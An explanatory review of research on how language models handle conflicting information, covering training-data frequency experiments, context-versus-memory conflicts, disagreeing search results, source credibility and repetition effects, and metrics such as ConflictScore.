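If models only reproduced the proportions of answers in their training data, a correct answer would have no advantage over an equally common mistake. Krestnikov tested this with 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab + c$. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch, so they had no prior knowledge of mathematics.

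The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This exaggerates any preference for the truth. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of ten possible errors 5%, because it can't predict which error will appear. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model has only matched the frequencies in its training text.

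Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the errors that the program generating them could have produced. If $p_0$ is the probability of the correct solution and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible errors, the correct solution's share is

$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_n}.$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many errors are possible.

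| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won | Random errors: share | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model favoured correct solutions over random errors by 9 percentage points, rather than the 37 that the pairwise comparison suggests. Small models also spread probability over solutions they have never seen, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. No model favoured correct solutions over those that followed a consistent false rule. The shares in that comparison fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter texts tend to have a higher probability.

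Another experiment shows that paired comparisons can be misleading. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, picking one at random for each problem, the correct solution's wins rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. An earlier version of the paper used the rise in wins as evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. Krestnikov has since withdrawn that argument and now presents the "compression" in the title as only a possible interpretation.

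The main contrast held in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Correct solutions had a share of about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent rule. When the models could learn to predict the error from a digit in the problem, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. This may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a preference for the false one, which was still less probable. In one exception to the main pattern, the correct solution had a 55.6% share in the 86-million-parameter model against a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem.

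These results apply only partly to rare facts. Correct solutions may have gained an advantage over unpredictable errors because a model can solve a new mathematics problem with rules it learned from other problems. But it can't work out a birth date from a name. The true date is as arbitrary as a false one, so there is little reason to expect even the modest preference that Krestnikov found.

Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs with the names replaced. When the replacement was consistent, such as Japan for France throughout, models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Random replacements couldn't be tested fairly because there were too many possible false versions to add up.

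The distinction between scattered and consistent errors does apply to dates. Suppose half the documents about an obscure person give the true birth date and the other half contain unrelated typing errors, spread evenly over ten dates. A model that matches these frequencies assigns the true date a probability of 50% and each wrong date 5%, so greedy decoding picks the true date. If the other half all copied the same mistake, the two dates are tied, and if the copied mistake is more common than the true date, the model will probably choose it. When false solutions following one rule made up 60% of Krestnikov's training text, the model preferred them in 72% of pairs. When they made up 80%, it preferred them in 90% of pairs.

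## What models do when the documents they are given disagree

Suppose a model must answer when Mother Teresa was born, using an IMDb page and a Poem of Quotes page that list different dates. It doesn't have to recall either date. This open-book test measures whether the model notices that the pages disagree, and whether it then reports both dates or picks one. A single page can also conflict with the date stored in the model's weights.

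### One document against the model's memory

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, a model still answered "Germany".

They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of responses that keep the original answer and $p_s$ is the share that switch to the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

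$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

A model that keeps the original answer 20% of the time, switches 50% of the time and says something else 30% of the time has a ratio of 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%. Models trained on questions typed into Google kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles up to 75%. Larger models had higher ratios.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models resisted the altered passages because the passages were incoherent. For example, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." when given a text saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a coherent new passage in support of each rival answer. When eight models saw only these passages, most of them nearly always switched to the rival answer.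 The memorisation ratio on PopQA questions was 4% for ChatGPT and 9% for GPT-4.

The models kept their earlier answer more often when they also saw a passage supporting it. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio was 65%, and it reached about 80% for the most popular subjects. But GPT-4 had written the passage supporting its answer and ChatGPT had written the other, so GPT-4's preference may partly reflect the style or quality of its own text. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its earlier answer came first and 83% when it came second.

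### What makes a model keep its old answer

Longpre and colleagues replaced true answers with false ones. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, many of the models' own answers were wrong, but the rival passages were ChatGPT's inventions, whether or not the answer they supported was true. People normally supply real documents, to correct or update what a model has learned. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested this more realistic case in three stages:

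1. They asked each model questions closed-book, from six existing datasets.
2. They dropped every question that the model got right, and every answer that the document didn't contradict.
3. They asked the remaining questions again, this time with a real document containing the right answer.

Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their old answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Llama 2 and Mixtral switched to the right answer about 77% of the time on average. Most of their errors were new wrong answers, so they misread the document much more often than they ignored it.

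When a model did keep its old answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. For example, a model had named Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document said Coldplay headlined the show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model still answered "Beyoncé". Among the documents that did not change Llama 2's answer, 32% to 88% contained the old answer, compared with 5% to 28% of all the documents.

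Two further experiments support this explanation. Hiding the old answer in the document made Llama 2 keep it less often, and the rate on the Google questions fell from 1.4% to 0.7%. Adding the old answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text", raised the rate from 1.4% to 12.5%. Some of that increase may be simple copying, because the added name came right before the question.

Artificial conflicts can't reveal this effect if they replace every mention of the old answer. They can also make a sensible response look like a failure, since a model that rejects a false claim about a war with Taiwan is right about history. The same caution applies to the altered passages in DYNAMICQA.

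This bias is a problem for disputed facts. The best document about Mother Teresa's birthday would mention both dates and explain the confusion, so a model that had learned the 27th might stick to that mistake because the date appears on the page, even though the page corrects it. Kortukov and colleagues found signs that larger models have less of this bias, and the models they tested are now old, so the risk may be smaller today.

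### How often search results conflict

Liu and colleagues found that Google results contained more than one answer for about a quarter of the unambiguous questions in QACC, their set of questions with search results. About 10% of all the questions had at least three different answers in the results, and 3% had at least four. Questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results almost 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for those beginning with "who".

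Taking the majority answer often isn't possible, because at least half of the search results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases. Keeping only results from trusted websites slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's score on questions with conflicting results, and lowered it more on other questions.

Three models matched the reference answer less often when the results conflicted. GPT-4o mini scored 43% with conflicts and 54% without, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 36% and 53%. Some of the gap may be because questions with conflicting results are harder anyway. The test measured how well models pick an answer, since the prompt asked for as few words as possible and marking allowed only one answer. A response that reported the disagreement would have failed.

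The figure of a quarter also depends on one person's label for each question, and that person saw only Google's short extracts. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that such extracts can make compatible pages look contradictory. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these were the dates of different events, such as the start of a company division and the release of a car.

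Annotators read longer passages from the pages and sorted 458 questions by the kind of conflict in the search results. Each kind calls for a different response.

| What the search results contain | Questions | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | 161 | Gives it plainly |
| Different answers that can all be true | 115 | Combines them without presenting a dispute |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describes the disagreement neutrally |
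| Outdated information | 62 | Gives the newest answer |
| False information | 5 | Ignores the false source |

These counts don't show how common each kind is on the web, because Cattan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts. Even so, false information was rare. In one of the five cases, a website gave the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break* as 30 May 2017. The season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May, so the website had probably confused the two dates.

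A model has to work out why the sources disagree before it can choose the right response. Models often failed to respond appropriately to the conflict, but they did substantially better when asked to reason about it first.

### Reporting both accounts

In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) tested whether models report a conflict between two equally credible passages. They checked 261 warnings of inconsistency that Wikipedia editors had attached to articles, confirmed 130, and wrote 253 questions. In one example, a passage says that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and another says two. The conflict is less obvious in about a third of the questions. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other says only that 1,959 people were aboard and 1,195 died, which implies 764 survivors.

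People marked five models' responses to 48 of the questions. A response got full marks if it gave both answers, made clear that they conflict and didn't favour either. With an ordinary prompt, the models got full marks on 2% to 10% of the questions and usually gave only one answer. An instruction to consider conflicting information raised the top score, achieved by Llama 3 70B, from 10% to 44%. The model's score rose from 13% to 60% on obvious conflicts, but only from 6% to 18% on conflicts that required reasoning.

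GPT-4 got full marks only 10% of the time even with the instruction, yet when asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, it found and explained the contradiction in about 88% of cases. When Hou and colleagues edited the passages to remove the contradictions, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as consistent and invented conflicts in the rest. The 88% figure may therefore overstate how often GPT-4 notices conflicts that it doesn't report.

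Its high detection rate is therefore less useful than it seems. Suppose a quarter of questions have conflicting documents, as in QACC, and a model flags 88% of those and 56% of the others. The share of its warnings that are right is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.88}{0.25 \times 0.88 + 0.75 \times 0.56} \approx 34\%.$$

False alarms matter less if a person checks every alarm. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes that systems built on language models can already help people find contradictions in Wikipedia this way.

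The marking rule also works better when the conflicting passages are equally credible than when one is mistaken. An answer such as "She was born on 26 August, although some sources wrongly give the 27th" would get only partial credit, because it favours one date.

Real searches return more than two passages, and some of the answers in them may be compatible. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan et al., 2025) introduces NatConfQA to test whether models can find every answer and identify which pairs conflict. NatConfQA draws on health and climate claims for which fact-checkers had collected evidence on both sides. Its 677 questions come with 5.6 passages each on average, and 269 of them involve a conflict.

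One question is how much the sea level will rise in the coming decades. The passages give three answers: several metres in 50, 100 or 200 years; 59 centimetres this century; and 30 to 130 centimetres by 2100. The reference marks the first answer as conflicting with each of the other two, which don't conflict with each other. A response that gives all three answers but contrasts only the first two has therefore found one of the two conflicts. This example is debatable, since a rise of several metres over 200 years could include 59 centimetres in the first 100 years.

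The table shows results for four of the eight models on the questions with conflicts. The "alerted" columns show results with a prompt that asks the model to point out any conflicts.

| Model | Answers found | Answers found, alerted | Conflicts reported | Conflicts reported, alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 71% | 78% | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 71% | 62% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 57% | 51% | 64% |
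| GPT-4o | 59% | 66% | 38% | 65% |

All eight models reported more conflicts when alerted to possible conflicts. The gain was smallest on questions that mix conflicting and compatible answers, where the average rose only from 46% to 53%. Without the alert, even o3 left out 29% of the answers, although all of them were in the passages. The models that were tested on questions without conflicts were much better at finding answers to those questions, so conflicts seem to make models omit answers as well as leave disagreements unmentioned. The alert slightly lowered answer quality on the questions without conflicts, by up to 5.5 points.

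A person read 160 responses to questions where the documents disagreed and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the faulty responses, the model chose one answer and ignored the others. In 17%, it combined the answers into a vaguer one, for example by averaging the numbers, and in 13% it made up information that seemed to resolve the conflict. Making up information is arguably worse than leaving out an answer, because it gives the user a false reason to stop looking.

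### Credible sources and repeated text

When a model picks one side, it should consider where each account comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models with facts about invented people, places and products. The models saw two tables that differed in one value and had to choose between the values. The tables came either without sources or with invented ones, such as a government agency or a social media user. The measure of source preference is the change in the probability of answer $A$ when the sources are added:

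$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

Suppose a model gives two birth dates a probability of 50% each. Suppose the prompt then names a government register as the source of the first date and a social media user as the source of the second. If the first date's probability rises to 70%, the model's preference for the register is 20 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. This is a reasonable default, though an individual can be right when an institution is wrong.

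Repeating the social media table overturned the models' preference for the government value. Schuster and colleagues showed the government table once and the social media table twice, with the same username on both copies. The second copy added no evidence, but it shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 points, and all of them then favoured the social media value. Two copies from different users shifted it only slightly more, by 34 points. When a single table named both users as its sources, so that no text was repeated, the shift averaged 6 points and the models still favoured the government value. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models far more than naming a second user did.

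This is a serious weakness for a fact like Mother Teresa's birthday. If a search returns one careful biography and several websites that copied the 27th from the same book, a model may choose the 27th over the biography's date. Telling models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma 3 model to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as it had given when the table appeared once. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when a government agency and a social media user disagreed.

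The experiment isolates the effect of repetition well, but its conditions differ from ordinary use. The models couldn't reason before they chose, and the copies were identical, whereas websites that repeat a claim usually reword it. The main tests also made the models choose an answer when "can't be answered" would often have been the best response. When Schuster and colleagues added that option, nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less, even when neither of the two tables had a source.

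### Measuring whether an answer acknowledges the conflict

Most measures of accuracy count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so "born on 27 August" passes as long as one page says so. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, also count the documents that contradict it. A language model splits a response into $n$ separate claims and compares each claim with every document. For claim $i$, $D_i^+$ is the set of documents that support it and $D_i^-$ is the set that contradict it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

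$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[D_i^+ \neq \emptyset \text{ and } D_i^- \neq \emptyset\right]$$

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|}$$

CS-C is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. If four out of six claims have documents on both sides, CS-C is 0.67. CS-R also reflects how many documents are on each side. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so that a claim covering both accounts isn't penalised.

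The table applies the definitions to answers about Mother Teresa, with one document for each date.

| Answer | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| "26 August 1910" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "26 or 27 August 1910, depending on the source" | 0 | 0 |
| "August 1910" | 0 | 0 |
| "25 August 1910" | 0 | 1 |

The second answer rightly gets the best possible score, but so does the third, which avoids the question. The invented date in the last row gets a perfect CS-C because no document supports it, so CS-C should be read with CS-R or an ordinary accuracy check. Copies are a problem here too. If nine pages give the 27th and one gives the 26th, the answer "the 27th" has a CS-R of 0.1 and "the 26th" has 0.9. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge that the scores treat all documents as equally reliable.

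With this method, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90% of the conflicts in 2,293 test cases, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The researchers read 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to faulty reference labels.

Three models then wrote short reports on 100 topics from passages that disagreed. With a plain prompt, CS-C was 0.51 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3-32B, so about half of the claims asserted one side of a point on which the documents disagreed. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. More detailed instructions did no better, and raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.56.

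These gains are much smaller than those on WikiContradict and NatConfQA, perhaps partly because the method splits each response into claims. A good answer such as "One source gives the 26th and another gives the 27th" could be split into two claims and counted as two conflicts. The detailed instructions asked for this kind of attribution, so the scores may understate how much the models improved.

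Telling a model about the conflicts in its first answer can help it correct mistakes. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA with search results, this feedback raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only asked it to weigh the evidence. Among the questions where the method found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. One model switched to the wrong answer on whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore because several of the documents overstated the law.

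### How far search solves the long-tail problem

Search can give a model an account it never learned or can't recall. On the rarest questions in PopQA, giving models documents helped far more than making them larger. Models with search tools also score nearly 100% on SimpleQA Verified, but that benchmark excludes questions with conflicting sources. When a fact is disputed, the search also has to find both accounts, and the model has to report them.

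If one web page in ten gives the 27th, ten pages chosen at random would include that date with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 62% of conflicts on NatConfQA without an alert. At that rate, the user would learn of the second date about 40% of the time. If the ten pages were all copies of three original sources, the chance that they included the second date would be only 27%. Search engines don't choose pages at random, though, and an obscure subject may have only one or two pages.

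A search that returns only one account can make an answer less complete. A model that would give both dates from memory might give only the 27th after reading the Catt Center's page, since models usually adopt the answer in a single coherent document. One possible remedy is to ask the model for every account it can recall before it searches, then search for support for each separately. The system would also need to read full pages, because short extracts can suggest conflicts that don't exist, and to recognise copies, so that it doesn't count one source several times.

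Almost all of these results come from experiments in which researchers chose the passages, so they are only a rough guide to commercial search assistants. But in September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved several reliable documents with differing views, but answered that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone and didn't mention exceptions such as severe allergies. This one answer shows that a live assistant can leave out a conflict between its sources, but not how often this happens or whether newer versions still do it.
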